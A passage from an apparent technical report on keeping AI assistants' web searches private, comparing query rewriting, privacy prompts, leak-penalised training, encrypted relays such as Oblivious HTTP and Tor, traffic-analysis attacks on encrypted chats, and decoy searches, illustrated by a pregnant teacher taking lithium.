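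The teacher's search for a psychiatrist also needs a location. Her assistant could search for "perinatal psychiatrist [region]" and then pick out the practices nearest her town from the results. The search provider would learn her region but not her town. This works if the regional results include those practices, though a small one might not rank high enough to appear.

Generalising only the location would do little to protect her anonymity. The estimates below use the earlier assumptions and two more: the region has a million people, and one pregnant woman in 20 takes a psychiatric medicine.

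| What the three queries reveal together | Expected number of women in early pregnancy who fit |
|---|---|
| Town, teacher, lithium | 0.002 |
| Region, teacher, lithium | 0.1 |
| Region, lithium | 2.5 |
| Region, teacher, psychiatric medicine | 5 |
| Region, psychiatric medicine | 125 |

If the assistant changes only the town, the chance that a second woman fits the description is still only one in ten. To hide the teacher among more than a hundred women, the assistant has to make her town and medicine less specific and leave out her job. Searching for "employee pregnancy disclosure rights" would probably be almost as useful to her, unless teachers have their own rules. Searching for "psychiatric medicine first trimester risks" could be much less useful, because the results might be mostly about antidepressants, and she needs to know about lithium.

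Removing a detail from one query does not hide it if another query implies it. If the assistant dropped "first trimester" from the lithium query, the word "perinatal" in the psychiatrist query would still suggest that she was pregnant or had recently given birth.

### Why placeholders don't work in a search

Many privacy tools replace a detail with a placeholder or a false value, send the altered text to a remote language model, and put the real detail back into the reply. *AgentGrad* (2026), for example, includes instructions that tell a local model to use placeholders such as "[Company Name]" and "[Major European City]". If the teacher wanted a letter to her head teacher, a remote model could write it to "[NAME]" at "[SCHOOL]", and software on her laptop could fill in the real names.

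A search engine can't work with placeholders. If a user is looking for a psychiatrist nearby and software replaces the name of her town with "[TOWN]", the search engine looks for pages that match the word "town". The results won't include a psychiatrist near her, and they won't contain a placeholder for the software to replace with the town's name.

Replacing private details with false ones is no better. *PRIV-QA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that replaces sensitive words with similar ones, then uses a second model to restore the originals and correct any errors in the reply. For a letter, sending the remote model the wrong town doesn't matter much, because the right one can be restored afterwards. But a search for psychiatrists in the wrong town returns practices there, and restoring the original town's name doesn't correct the results. Replacing lithium with another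 medicine would be worse, since the teacher might get that medicine's risks presented as lithium's.

False details can also harm a language model's answers. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared deleting private details with replacing them in 384 requests, using a model to score the quality of the answers. When the user wanted a specific task done and the private detail concerned health, deletion scored about 14 points higher than replacement, apparently because the false detail led the language model to solve the wrong problem. When the user mainly wanted personal support, replacing health details scored 1.6 points higher than deleting them. A factual search is closer to the first case, so when a detail has to be removed, deleting or generalising it is safer than replacing it with a false one.

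### Rewriting a request for its purpose

A more flexible approach is to have a trusted model rewrite the whole request. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example. A small model on the user's hardware writes a version of the request with fewer private details and sends it to a stronger remote model. The small model then combines the reply with the original request to produce the final answer.

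For instance, one user wanted an email applying for a job at Wipro in Noida. PAPILLON sent the remote model a request for a formal email about a job in "the operations department" of an unnamed company. The local model still had the company's name and could add it afterwards.

The researchers tested PAPILLON on 237 real requests to ChatGPT and GPT-4 that contained personal details. GPT-4o-mini was the remote model, and another language model judged whether each answer was at least as good as the one the user originally received.

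| Method | Answers at least as good | Private details sent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, original request | 88.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, details redacted | 77.2% | 0% |
| PAPILLON with Llama-3.1-8B as the local model | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 81.5% | 0% |

Simple redaction lowered quality by 11 percentage points, and PAPILLON recovered most of that loss. But the local model scored 81.5% on its own, without sending anything out, so using the remote model added only four points. PAPILLON's queries also sometimes failed to match the user's request. In one case, the query was about cheap transport when the user wanted an email rewritten.

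PAPILLON looks mainly for personal identifiers. More recent work examines whether the task needs each detail, using contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Five things determine this: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, the teacher's psychiatrist can properly know that she takes lithium, but it would breach her privacy if the same fact reached her head teacher's inbox.

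Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, turn this into a simple test: a detail should go to the remote model only if the model needs it for the task. A peanut allergy matters in a request for hiking snacks but not in a request for a Python script. The researchers acknowledge that the test is narrower than Nissenbaum's theory. A search may need a detail that the user would still rather not send.

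They labelled the details in 3,167 requests as needed or unneeded and trained a small model to rewrite such requests. During training, each rewrite received a score *R*. If it contained any unneeded private detail, *R* was −1. Otherwise,

*R* = *ρ*^α × *L*

where *ρ* is the share of needed details that the rewrite kept, α is a number between 0 and 1, and *L* is a factor that falls below 1 if the rewrite is too long. Since α is less than 1, keeping the first few needed details raises the score most. Both parts of the score turned out to be necessary. Without the penalty for leaks, 49.7% of rewrites in the general test leaked something. Without the reward for keeping needed details, the model kept only 29.9% of them in medical questions.

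The table compares this rewriter with other methods. GPT-4o was the remote model. A local model with 7 billion parameters wrote the final answer, except with Presidio, where GPT-4o's answer went straight to the user. PUFT is an earlier method that uses prompts instead of training.

| Method | General requests with a leak | General answers as good as unprotected GPT-4o's | Medical questions with a leak | Medical questions answered correctly |
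|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | 0% | 89.9% | 0% | 47.3% |
| Presidio | 89.6% | 89.2% | 1.8% | 64.2% |
| PAPILLON | 6.9% | 93.5% | 55.0% | 59.0% |
| PUFT | 7.6% | 96.0% | 20.3% | 49.0% |
| Huang and colleagues' rewriter | 8.0% | 95.3% | 4.2% | 62.0% |

The new rewriter's advantage is that it did well on both general requests and medical questions, though it did not come first on any measure. PAPILLON and PUFT leaked slightly less on general requests. Presidio leaked less and scored higher on medical questions, but it leaked private details in nearly nine out of ten general requests.

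These leak rates cover only the unneeded details that the researchers had listed in advance. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini look for leaks more broadly, including details that could identify someone in combination, and it found at least one leak in 68.4% of their model's rewrites. GPT-4o-mini may have counted some details that the task needed, but the result still suggests that 8% and 4.2% are too low.

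In 6.6% of cases, the new rewriter also added a sensitive detail that wasn't in the original, such as a pet Chihuahua in a question about a child's heart. An invented detail in a search query could lead to the wrong pages.

All these rewriting systems were built for requests to language models, so their scores may not carry over to search. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, report that GPT-5 could maintain the quality of its answers with 85.7% redaction. A search engine has much less to work with, since a query may contain only four or five words. Zhou and colleagues also found that models asked to predict the least revealing version of a prompt tended to overshare, often generalising details they could have removed.

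A rewriter that removes details the search doesn't need would probably leave "lithium first trimester risks" unchanged, because the search needs every word. It would help more with "lithium pregnant teacher [town]", where the job and town are irrelevant to a question about the medicine. But it checks each query separately, so the search provider could still link the teacher's three queries even if each contained only necessary details.

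### Asking the user first

Only the teacher can say whether she minds a search company seeing the name of her town. Casper warns users and leaves that kind of decision to them, and ToolMinimize can ask the user for confirmation when its confidence in a rewrite is low.

Showing the user all the search queries for a task together would help, since each one may look harmless on its own. The assistant could let the teacher choose between searching her town and searching the region, and explain that the regional search might miss small practices.

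Users may stop reading these questions if there are too many, as with the confirmations in OpenAI's Safe Url. Asking only about sensitive topics such as health, money and named people would make the questions easier to take seriously, but the assistant would miss some queries that are private for less obvious reasons.

### Telling the assistant to be careful

Another option is to tell the assistant not to put private details in its queries. In Li and Xu's study, instructions with examples reduced the share of calls with unneeded private details from 81.5% to 36.0% for GPT-4o and from 87.5% to 50.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Llama-3.3-70B, the share fell only from 81.0% to 76.2%. Requests about addiction, child custody, sexual health clinics, rehab and bankruptcy led to leaks regardless of the instructions.

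Gurung and colleagues tried a privacy prompt in their tests with invented company files. They warned the agent that outsiders might see its web searches, and told it to treat everything in the files as private and not to leak any of it in them. The table gives the share of question chains in which the observer recovered a private fact, and the share that the agent solved.

| Model | Leaked, no prompt | Leaked, with prompt | Solved, no prompt | Solved, with prompt |
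|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 25.5% | 48.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.4% | 27.2% | 48.4% | 50.1% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 39.6% | 39.9% | 51.4% | 51.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.9% | 34.8% | 52.4% | 58.3% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 19.1% | 17.9% | 15.2% | 25.6% |
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 9.7% | 1.9% | 63.6% | 60.8% |

The prompt greatly reduced leakage for Gemma4-31B-IT and made no real difference for StepFun-3.5-Flash. Where it helped, it seems to have done so mainly by making the agents search the web less. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for example, went from 3.8 web queries per chain to 3.2. But Gemma-3-4B-IT, which had hardly searched at all without the prompt, searched more with it. Its web queries rose from 0.3 to 1.1 per chain, and its leakage rose from 0.7% to 3.0%.

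An instruction like this is very easy to add, but a provider would have to test it on each model. In the shopping tests described earlier, telling an agent to ignore irrelevant information increased oversharing.

### Training the assistant to write less revealing queries

A developer can also train the assistant to write better queries. Gurung and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for what it does, and gradually becomes more likely to repeat the actions that score well.

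Qwen3-4B-Instruct was first trained only to succeed at the tasks, earning points for searching in the right place, finding the right document and choosing to read it. The share of chains it solved rose from 48.7% to 59.3%, but leakage rose from 34.0% to 51.8%. The trained model sent 7.4 web queries per chain instead of 3.8, which gave the observer more information. A company that trains its assistant only to give better answers could therefore unintentionally make the assistant's searches less private.

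The researchers then trained another copy of the original model with an added penalty for leaks. Having a large model judge every query would have been too expensive, so they trained a small classifier to estimate the probability, *P*, that a list of queries reveals a private fact. In testing, the classifier caught 76.3% of the lists that leaked, and 62.5% of the lists it flagged had leaked.

The penalty has two parts. The agent sends its queries in batches, and the direct penalty measures what a new batch, *w*, reveals by itself:

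*c*(direct) = max(0, *P*(*w*) − 0.5)

The mosaic penalty measures what the new batch adds to earlier ones. Here *W* is the new batch together with the earlier batches for the current question and the question before it, and *W* − *w* is the same list without the new batch:

*c*(mosaic) = max(0, *P*(*W*) − max(*P*(*W* − *w*), 0.5))

Training subtracts the larger of the two penalties from the agent's score. The 0.5 means that the agent is not penalised when a leak is less likely than not.

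In the earlier example of Lee's Market, the agent has sent two queries about the company's traffic growth, and the classifier puts the chance of a leak at 0.4 (the probabilities here are invented). The agent then sends a third query, about the year in which Instagram's content share was 15%. By itself, this query has a leak probability of 0.2, so the direct penalty is zero. All three queries together have a leak probability of 0.85, so the mosaic penalty is 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35. If the third query finds the right document, the agent earns 1.25 points minus the penalty, which leaves 0.90. A query that found the same document without revealing the figure would earn the full 1.25.

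If the earlier queries had already reached 0.8, the penalty for the new one would be only 0.05. The agent is therefore penalised for what each batch adds to earlier leaks.

With this training, leakage fell to 6.5% and the model solved 58.1% of the chains, nearly as many as after training for success alone. Both penalties contributed, since leakage was 15.1% with only the direct penalty and 14.5% with only a version of the mosaic penalty that ignored what a batch revealed by itself.

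The model achieved this by wording its web queries differently, though it sent more of them than before training, 5.1 per chain. The share that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%. For the earlier question about MediConn's move to the cloud, it no longer named the company and searched for "healthcare technology cloud migration trends 2024-2025". It also searched the company's own files more, 7.8 times per chain instead of 4.9, which makes sense because the company's figures were there.

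Gurung and colleagues also tried deleting details from the finished queries. One filter removed the company's name and any names, dates or figures that the agent had already seen in the private files. A stricter filter removed all names, dates and figures, wherever they came from.

| Version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Filter | Chains solved | Private fact leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 48.7% | 34.0% |
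| Untrained | Details seen in files | 48.8% | 11.6% |
| Untrained | All names, dates and figures | 42.5% | 3.8% |
| Trained for success only | None | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained for success only | Details seen in files | 57.1% | 17.1% |
| Trained for success and privacy | None | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| Trained for success and privacy | Details seen in files | 57.5% | 2.0% |
| Trained for success and privacy | All names, dates and figures | 52.6% | 1.1% |

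The first filter needs no training, and it cut the untrained model's leakage by two-thirds without reducing the number of chains solved. That number may have held up partly because the agent searched a fixed collection of saved pages, where a vague query can still find the right one. On the open web, far more pages would match the same query. The filter would delete the teacher's town from her psychiatrist query, because she had mentioned it in the conversation, but would leave "lithium" in, because ordinary named-entity recognisers have no category for medicines.

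Choosing a different model can work better than training. With the privacy prompt but no special training, Gemma4-31B-IT leaked in 1.9% of chains and solved 60.8%, beating the specially trained Qwen model on both counts. But it is nearly eight times the size, which matters to anyone who wants to run it on a laptop.

The 6.5% figure also depends on the evaluator. StepFun-3.5-Flash judged both the examples used to train the classifier and the final results. On a smaller set of 100 chains, StepFun found leaks in 7.3% after the privacy training, while Claude Opus 4.7 found them in 14.3%, down from 52.0% before the training. The improvement was large with either evaluator.

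After training, Opus could still work out what the agent was researching in 75.7% of the chains, down from 96.3%. To protect people like the teacher, a developer would also have to penalise queries that reveal the topic, but a search engine needs the topic to find relevant results.

### Where the rewriting runs

The same rewriting method can protect against different observers, depending on where it runs.

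| Where private details are removed | What the assistant provider sees | What the search provider sees |
|---|---|---|
| On the user's device, before the conversation reaches a hosted assistant | The edited conversation | Queries written from the edited conversation |
| On the assistant provider's servers | The whole conversation | The edited queries |
| On the user's device, with an assistant that also runs there | Nothing | The edited queries |

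Casper and PAPILLON edit text on the user's side. If the teacher's laptop removes her school's name from a message before sending it to ChatGPT, OpenAI doesn't receive the name in that message, and ChatGPT can't copy it from there into a search. However, the name may already be in ChatGPT's memory from an earlier chat. A browser extension like Casper also can't check the search queries that ChatGPT writes later, because OpenAI's servers send them.

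The assistant's provider can check every query for private details just before sending it, including details that come from memories or files. This filter protects users from the search engine but not from the assistant's provider, which still has the whole conversation. Chong and colleagues object that users can't inspect such a filter and that the provider may have reasons to keep the data. An employer that runs its own assistant could put the filter on its own servers and check how it works.

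Running everything on a personal device limits how capable the rewriter can be. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters, Veilmind-4B, to find and edit private details locally. It found 72.7% of them, close to the 77.4% found by the much larger model used to train it. But even in its stricter privacy mode, it left 40.5% of the sensitive statements in the requests it sent. PAPILLON's best results came from a model twice the size of Veilmind-4B, which the researchers ran on a data-centre graphics card.

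Using a stronger remote model to filter out private details can expose those details to the model's provider. ToolMinimize normally runs without a language model and takes about two milliseconds. It also has an optional, more accurate check that uses GPT-4o to judge whether the task needs each private detail. This check takes about 800 milliseconds and, if GPT-4o runs on OpenAI's servers, sends the details to OpenAI. That might add little risk for someone who already uses ChatGPT, but it would remove the protection for someone who runs an assistant at home to keep conversations away from OpenAI.

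The teacher could use a filter on her laptop to remove her name, her school and her head teacher from the conversation and still get useful advice. But she couldn't remove the mention of lithium and still ask a hosted assistant about its risks. To keep that from the assistant provider, she would need an assistant that runs on her own computer, and its search query would still have to name the drug.

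## Encrypted connections and relays that hide who is asking

A search provider needs the word "lithium" to find pages about the drug, but it doesn't need to know who is asking. Encrypting the connection stops outsiders from reading the query on its way, but the search provider still sees the network address it came from. Hiding that address requires a relay, a server that passes a request on so that the recipient sees the relay's address instead of the user's.

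### What TLS protects

Websites and apps normally encrypt their connections with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the technology behind "https" addresses. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) defines the current version, which is designed to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and forgery. The user's device and the server first agree on secret keys, using a method that doesn't reveal the keys to anyone listening. The server then sends an encrypted certificate to prove its identity, and both sides encrypt everything they send afterwards.

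Whoever is at the far end of a TLS connection decrypts what arrives. When a hosted assistant looks something up for the teacher, it may use three separate connections:

| Connection | What outsiders can't read | Who decrypts it |
|---|---|---|
| Her laptop to the assistant provider | The conversation | The assistant provider |
| Assistant provider to search provider | The query and the results | The search provider |
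| Assistant provider to a psychiatrist's website | Which page the assistant opens, and its contents | The website |

The school therefore can't read the teacher's conversation by watching its Wi-Fi, unless she is using a school laptop with monitoring software on it. Someone tapping the line between OpenAI and Bing couldn't read "lithium first trimester risks" either, but Bing can. If an intermediary handles the search, it also decrypts the query, then encrypts it again for the search engine.

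TLS encrypts text in transit but does not hide it from the recipient, which may be a company the user never thought of. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and recorded where the browser sent data. One chatbot, Genspark, put the whole prompt into the address of an embedded Google map. As the intended recipient, Google could read the prompt despite the encryption, and it may also have received cookies that could link the prompt to the user's Google account.

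A company that says it encrypts searches may instead mean that it encrypts the log stored on its disks. A thief who takes a disk or a backup then can't read the log. But the company has the key and can decrypt the log for its own analysts or to comply with a court order. A hacker who takes over an account with access to the log may also be able to read it. Encrypting the log doesn't shorten the 30 or 90 days a company keeps it, or limit what the company does with it.

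### The site name that TLS leaves visible

When a device opens a TLS connection, it normally sends the site's name in plain text, because one server may host many sites. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), which became a proposed internet standard in March 2026, describes a way to hide that name. The device encrypts its real opening message, including the site's name, with the hosting company's public key, and sends it inside an outer message that names only the hosting company. An observer can tell which hosting company the device is contacting, but not which of its sites.

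This works only if the site supports it and the device encrypts its DNS lookups, the requests that turn a site's name into an IP address. Unencrypted lookups reveal the name. It helps very little if a psychiatrist's website has its own IP address, because the address identifies the site. All of this matters most to people who run an assistant on their own computer.

### The assistant provider as a relay

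Hosted assistants already hide their users' network addresses from the search provider. OpenAI sends all users' queries from its own servers, so Bing receives OpenAI's address and, according to OpenAI, no information about the user's. The teacher's query arrives among queries from many other people.

However, OpenAI has her account, her address and the whole conversation. The arrangement protects her from Bing but not from OpenAI, or from anyone who hacks OpenAI or obtains her records through a court.

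If she runs an assistant on her own laptop instead, it may send queries straight to a search provider, which then sees her IP address. She could use a VPN, a service that relays all her traffic. The VPN company would see her IP address and normally the name of the search site, but TLS would hide her query from it. The search provider would see the query, but with the VPN's IP address instead of hers.

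A VPN also doesn't stop a search provider from linking requests sent over the same TLS connection, a weakness that *Oblivious HTTP* (Thomson and Wood, 2024) describes for relays of this kind. The provider can tell that the requests came from the same device, even if it doesn't know whose. Devices usually reuse connections because opening one takes time, so opening a new one for each query would prevent the linking but slow searches down.

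### Oblivious HTTP

Thomson and Wood's protocol, Oblivious HTTP, splits the knowledge between two organisations and also removes the link between requests. It became a proposed internet standard in January 2024, and they list search queries among its possible uses. If the teacher's local assistant and a search provider both supported it, a search would go like this:

1. The assistant obtains the search provider's public key. Anyone can encrypt a message with this key, but only the search provider can decrypt it.
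2. The assistant encrypts the query, generating new secret values each time so that the encryption doesn't link one query to another.
3. It sends the encrypted query to a relay run by a different organisation.
4. The relay passes the query on to the search provider's gateway, the server that handles decryption, without the teacher's address.
5. The gateway decrypts the query, gets the results and encrypts them so that only the teacher's assistant can read them.
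6. The relay sends the results back to the assistant, which decrypts them.

The relay has her address but can't read the query, and the search provider has the query but not her address. The table compares this with the other arrangements, assuming she doesn't log in to the search provider.

| Arrangement | Who has her address | Who reads the query | Who has both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local assistant, direct connection | Search provider | Search provider | Search provider |
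| Hosted assistant | Assistant provider | Assistant provider and search provider | Assistant provider |
| Local assistant with a VPN | VPN company | Search provider | Nobody, unless the two cooperate |
| Local assistant with Oblivious HTTP | Relay | Search provider | Nobody, unless the two cooperate |

If the relay and the search provider cooperated, they could identify her easily. The relay passes the encrypted message on unchanged, so the same message would appear in both companies' records, next to her address in one and her query in the other. Thomson and Wood therefore require that different organisations run the relay and the gateway. Users still have to trust that the two don't share records, and a court with power over both could order them to do so.

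A dishonest search provider could also link her queries without the relay's help by giving her a public key that nobody else has. Every query encrypted with that key would then be hers. To rule this out, her assistant needs a way to check that other users have received the same key.

Oblivious HTTP hides the sender only if the request itself doesn't identify her. A cookie, login or account key inside the encrypted message would undo the protection, because the gateway decrypts the whole message. This is a problem for local assistants, which often use a paid search service that requires an account key. Without that key, the search provider would need another way to charge for searches or limit abuse.

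For the same reason, Oblivious HTTP is poorly suited to the conversation itself. The teacher normally logs in to ChatGPT, and each new message depends on the earlier ones, so OpenAI has to know which messages belong together.

Using an encrypted relay adds modest overhead to a text search. Each request becomes at least two, which may add some delay, and the encryption takes some computing power and makes messages slightly larger. The bigger obstacle is that the search provider has to run a gateway and find someone willing to run a relay, so users can't switch the protection on alone.

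### Tor and Duck.ai

Tor is a free network that doesn't need the search provider's cooperation. It normally sends traffic through three relays run by volunteers, with a layer of encryption for each. No single relay operator can connect the teacher to the search site, because the first can see her address but not where her traffic is going, and the last can see which site she is contacting but not her address. TLS also stops the last operator from reading the query.

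Thomson and Wood say that Tor can give stronger guarantees than Oblivious HTTP but costs more to operate. Tor is also slower for the user, and some sites block it. An assistant that contacts a hundred sites for one question would probably run into both problems.

Tor doesn't fully conceal the size and timing of traffic, and researchers have used these to work out which websites people visit through it. The attacks work well in laboratories, but Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) note in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks on Cloud* that these results may not carry over to real networks.

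Duck.ai, a simpler service from the search company DuckDuckGo, passes users' prompts to other companies' language models without the users' IP addresses. The model's provider sees DuckDuckGo as the sender, but DuckDuckGo handles both the prompt and the user's connection, as OpenAI does when it sends queries to Bing. Users have to trust DuckDuckGo not to keep or combine the two.

In Jazlan and colleagues' test, 17 of the 20 chatbots shared some information with outside companies. Duck.ai, Gemini and Meta AI didn't, and the researchers saw Duck.ai contact only DuckDuckGo's own domain. But they recorded traffic from the browser, so they couldn't see what DuckDuckGo's servers then sent to the model providers.

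### When the words or the timing give the sender away

None of these relays changes the query, so a search for "lithium pregnant teacher [town]" can identify the teacher whether it comes from her laptop, OpenAI or Tor.

If her assistant sends three separate queries instead, Oblivious HTTP removes the technical links between them, but their timing may still link them. How likely that is depends on how busy the relay is.

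Suppose one query in 1,000 is about pregnancy and her three queries arrive within three seconds (these figures and those in the table are invented).

| Relay | Other queries in the same period | Of those, about pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 queries a second | 3,000 | 3 |
| 10 queries a second | 30 | 0.03 |
| 10 queries a second, with random delays of up to ten minutes | 6,000 | 6 |

On the busy relay, her three queries are mixed with about three others on the same subject, so the search provider can't be sure which ones came from the same person. The quiet relay usually carries no other pregnancy queries, so all three almost certainly come from one person. Random delays would hide her on the quiet relay too, but she might wait ten minutes for an answer. Thomson and Wood therefore say that a relay should delay requests only if users agree to it or at least know about it.

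Timing can also connect the teacher to her queries. Someone watching the traffic on both sides of a relay may be able to match a message going in with one coming out a moment later, even though both are encrypted. Padding messages to standard lengths makes this harder, as does heavy traffic.

The contents of a follow-up query can also link it to an earlier one. If a search provider received both queries from OpenAI's cancer-drug example a few seconds apart, it could guess that the one about CCR8 had led to the one about CHS-114, even if they came from different addresses.

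### What a local assistant's traffic reveals

Jeong and colleagues showed that when an assistant runs on the user's own computer, an internet provider can often infer its research topic from the sites it contacts. In *ANT* (2026), a dataset of agents' traffic, each page an agent opens appears as a DNS lookup followed by a download.

In the attack described by Jeong and colleagues, the attacker first gives an assistant known questions and records the sites it contacts for each one. The attacker then shows a language model five of these questions with their site lists, adds the list from a stranger's session, and asks what the stranger's question was.

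The researchers scored the guesses with their measure, OBELS, which breaks each question down into what the user wants to do, what kind of source they need and what the subject is. GPT-4 then compares the guess with the original on four points and scores each from 0 to 1. Comparing the wording would miss a guess such as "How do work visas differ across southern Europe?" when the real question was "Compare Italy and Spain's digital nomad visas", although both would send an assistant to similar sites.

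The table shows the average scores for 20 test questions. The last four rows are for GPT Researcher with a defence or with fewer sites visible.

| Assistant | Purpose | Kind of source | Subject | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.640 |
| AutoGen | 0.565 | 0.625 | 0.400 | 0.495 |
| Browser-Use | 0.540 | 0.590 | 0.390 | 0.485 |
| With one decoy question | 0.610 | 0.615 | 0.420 | 0.545 |
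| With five decoy questions | 0.565 | 0.590 | 0.395 | 0.500 |
| With 10% of the sites | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.395 | 0.485 |
| With 2% of the sites | 0.345 | 0.410 | 0.275 | 0.315 |

The study's 73% figure comes from the first two scores for GPT Researcher. It doesn't mean the attacker worked out 73% of the questions. The scale also seems to start well above zero, since the attacker still scored 0.345 and 0.410 with only 2% of the sites, or one or two sites.

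The subject scores were lower, so the attacker was better at guessing the kind of question than its details. In the teacher's case, an internet provider might work out that someone in her home was looking for mental health care during pregnancy, but not that she took lithium. The name of a local practice's website could still reveal her town.

GPT Researcher's results may overstate what an internet provider could do. The researchers took its list of sites from the program's own log, which leaves out the advertising and tracking services that web pages contact. AutoGen's traffic included these, and its scores were much lower. The attack also assumes that the observer sees the whole session and that nothing hides the sites' names. However, when the attacker saw only 40% of the sites, the score for purpose was 0.765, almost the same as with all of them.

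Agents' traffic may be no more revealing than other machine traffic. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) compared agents with microservices, the small programs that call one another inside large online systems. It used traffic patterns to identify the type of agent task with a score of 0.66 and the type of microservice request with a score of 0.92, where guessing would score 0.11. But 0.66 is still six times the score for guessing, and agents' tasks are more likely than microservice requests to concern somebody's health.

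### Building a profile over a week

Jeong and colleagues also tested whether an observer could profile a user over several sessions. They took 50 invented people, each with 32 traits such as age, job and political views, and had GPT-4o write questions for them that hinted at five of the traits. An assistant then researched three to five questions in each of seven sessions, to imitate a week's use.

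The attacker inferred at most 19 of the 32 traits for any one person with a similarity score above 0.7, and 12 to 14 was more typical. With three sessions, most people revealed six to ten.

The attacker did best on health insurance (0.98), veteran status (0.90) and employment status (0.88). The first two scores are less impressive than they look, because most American adults have health insurance and are not veterans, so someone who had seen no traffic could often guess right. Personality and habits were harder to infer.

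This attack works only if the attacker knows that all the sessions belong to the same person, for instance because they come from the same IP address. A VPN or Tor would hide both the address and the sites from the internet provider. But a VPN company can see the sites itself, and the researchers include VPN companies among the possible attackers.

### Hiding the sites or visiting fewer

The researchers tried two defences that don't need a relay. In the first, the assistant researches decoy questions alongside the real one. For example, a question about recognising depression in a friend might be accompanied by one comparing yoga and meditation for better sleep. One decoy cut the score for purpose from 0.770 to 0.610, and five cut it to 0.565, but with five the assistant had to research six questions instead of one. Mixing the sites from all the questions in random order worked less well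 than keeping each question's sites in their original order, and the study doesn't establish why.

For the week-long profiles, the decoys came from an invented person whose traits conflicted with the user's. The typical score for work-related traits fell by 24%, but the score for habits didn't change.

The second defence is to contact fewer revealing sites, by relying on the model's own knowledge or on large general sites such as Wikipedia. When the assistant contacted only a tenth of the sites, the attacker did about as badly as with several decoys. A language model rated the assistant's reports 8.54, compared with 8.55 before. Visiting fewer sites also saves time and bandwidth, so it seems the better defence to try first. It would be harder to use for the teacher's search for a psychiatrist, since the current details may be only on the practices' own websites.

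### Guessing the topic of an encrypted chat

A hosted assistant hides the list of sites from the teacher's internet provider, but her connection to the assistant can also reveal information. Chat assistants usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. TLS hides the words in each piece but adds only a fixed amount to its length, so an observer can work out how long each piece is and see when it arrives.

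In 2024, a team led by Roy Weiss used the lengths of the encrypted pieces to reconstruct 27% of assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Some companies then began adding random padding or sending several pieces together.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that an observer could often recognise the topic of an encrypted conversation. The two Microsoft researchers asked 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They trained software to identify the money-laundering conversations by the size and timing of the encrypted replies. For 17 of the models, the software scored above 98% on a measure that accounts for both missed conversations and false alarms.

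The researchers also estimated what would happen if only about one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find a fifth of these conversations with no false alarms. But if the observer found only a fifth, even one false alarm per 10,000 unrelated conversations would mean five false alarms for every correct match, and the researchers didn't have enough unrelated questions to measure such a low rate reliably. They advise interpreting the projections cautiously. They tested only one topic, so an observer interested in another, such as pregnancy, would have to train new software and might do better or worse.

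OpenAI and xAI made changes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, all before the study came out in November. OpenAI and Microsoft now add a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of a reply, which disguises its real length, and Mistral does something similar. Other companies declined to make changes or didn't respond.

In a test on GPT-4o-mini, run by Microsoft, the padding reduced the attack's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Yet Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, says the attack is no longer a practical risk on its service. That may be right, because a small loss of accuracy matters a lot when the observer is looking for one conversation in 10,000. But the timing of the pieces still reveals some information, and the researchers warn that better attacks could change this assessment.

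McDonald and Bar Or tried two other defences. Sending five tokens (words or parts of words) at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested, though not for GPT-4o-mini. Adding fake messages helped moderately but doubled or tripled the traffic.

More recent tests still find leaks. In September 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues identified which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as summarising a text or writing code, 76.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. They ran the models on their own server, so the result doesn't show how well the commercial services' padding works. Knowing that somebody asked for a summary also reveals far less than knowing that she asked about lithium.

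For people who are still concerned, Microsoft suggests using a VPN, avoiding very sensitive subjects on untrusted networks, and choosing a service that has added protection or sends its answers all at once. The teacher could also wait until she is off the school's Wi-Fi. Her home internet provider could still try the same attack, but it is less likely than her employer to care about the answer.

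## Decoy searches and random noise

A relay hides the teacher's address but not her words. Decoy queries are false searches sent alongside the real one, so that an observer who reads them all can't tell which she meant. Another method changes the words of the query at random. Both hide her real query from the search provider but not from the assistant provider, which has the conversation.

### Two ways to send decoys

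TrackMeNot, a Firefox extension, sends false searches in the background while its user browses. Howe and Nissenbaum (2008) count more than 350,000 downloads after its release in August 2006, the month of the AOL leak. It starts with phrases from news feeds and popular searches, and sends one at random every so often. It adds phrases from the results pages, so its list gradually moves towards subjects the user searches for. It can also click on results and send bursts of related searches, as a person might. The extension still runs, but its last update was in November 2019, according to *The search engine deceiver* (2025).

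GooPIR, a program for searching Google, joins the real query and *k* − 1 decoys with the word OR and sends them as a single search. It then keeps only the results that contain the user's own words. To build a decoy, it replaces each word of the real query with a dictionary word that is about as common. "Lithium first trimester risks" might be sent with something like "walnut early plumbing visits".

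### How implausible decoys give the real query away

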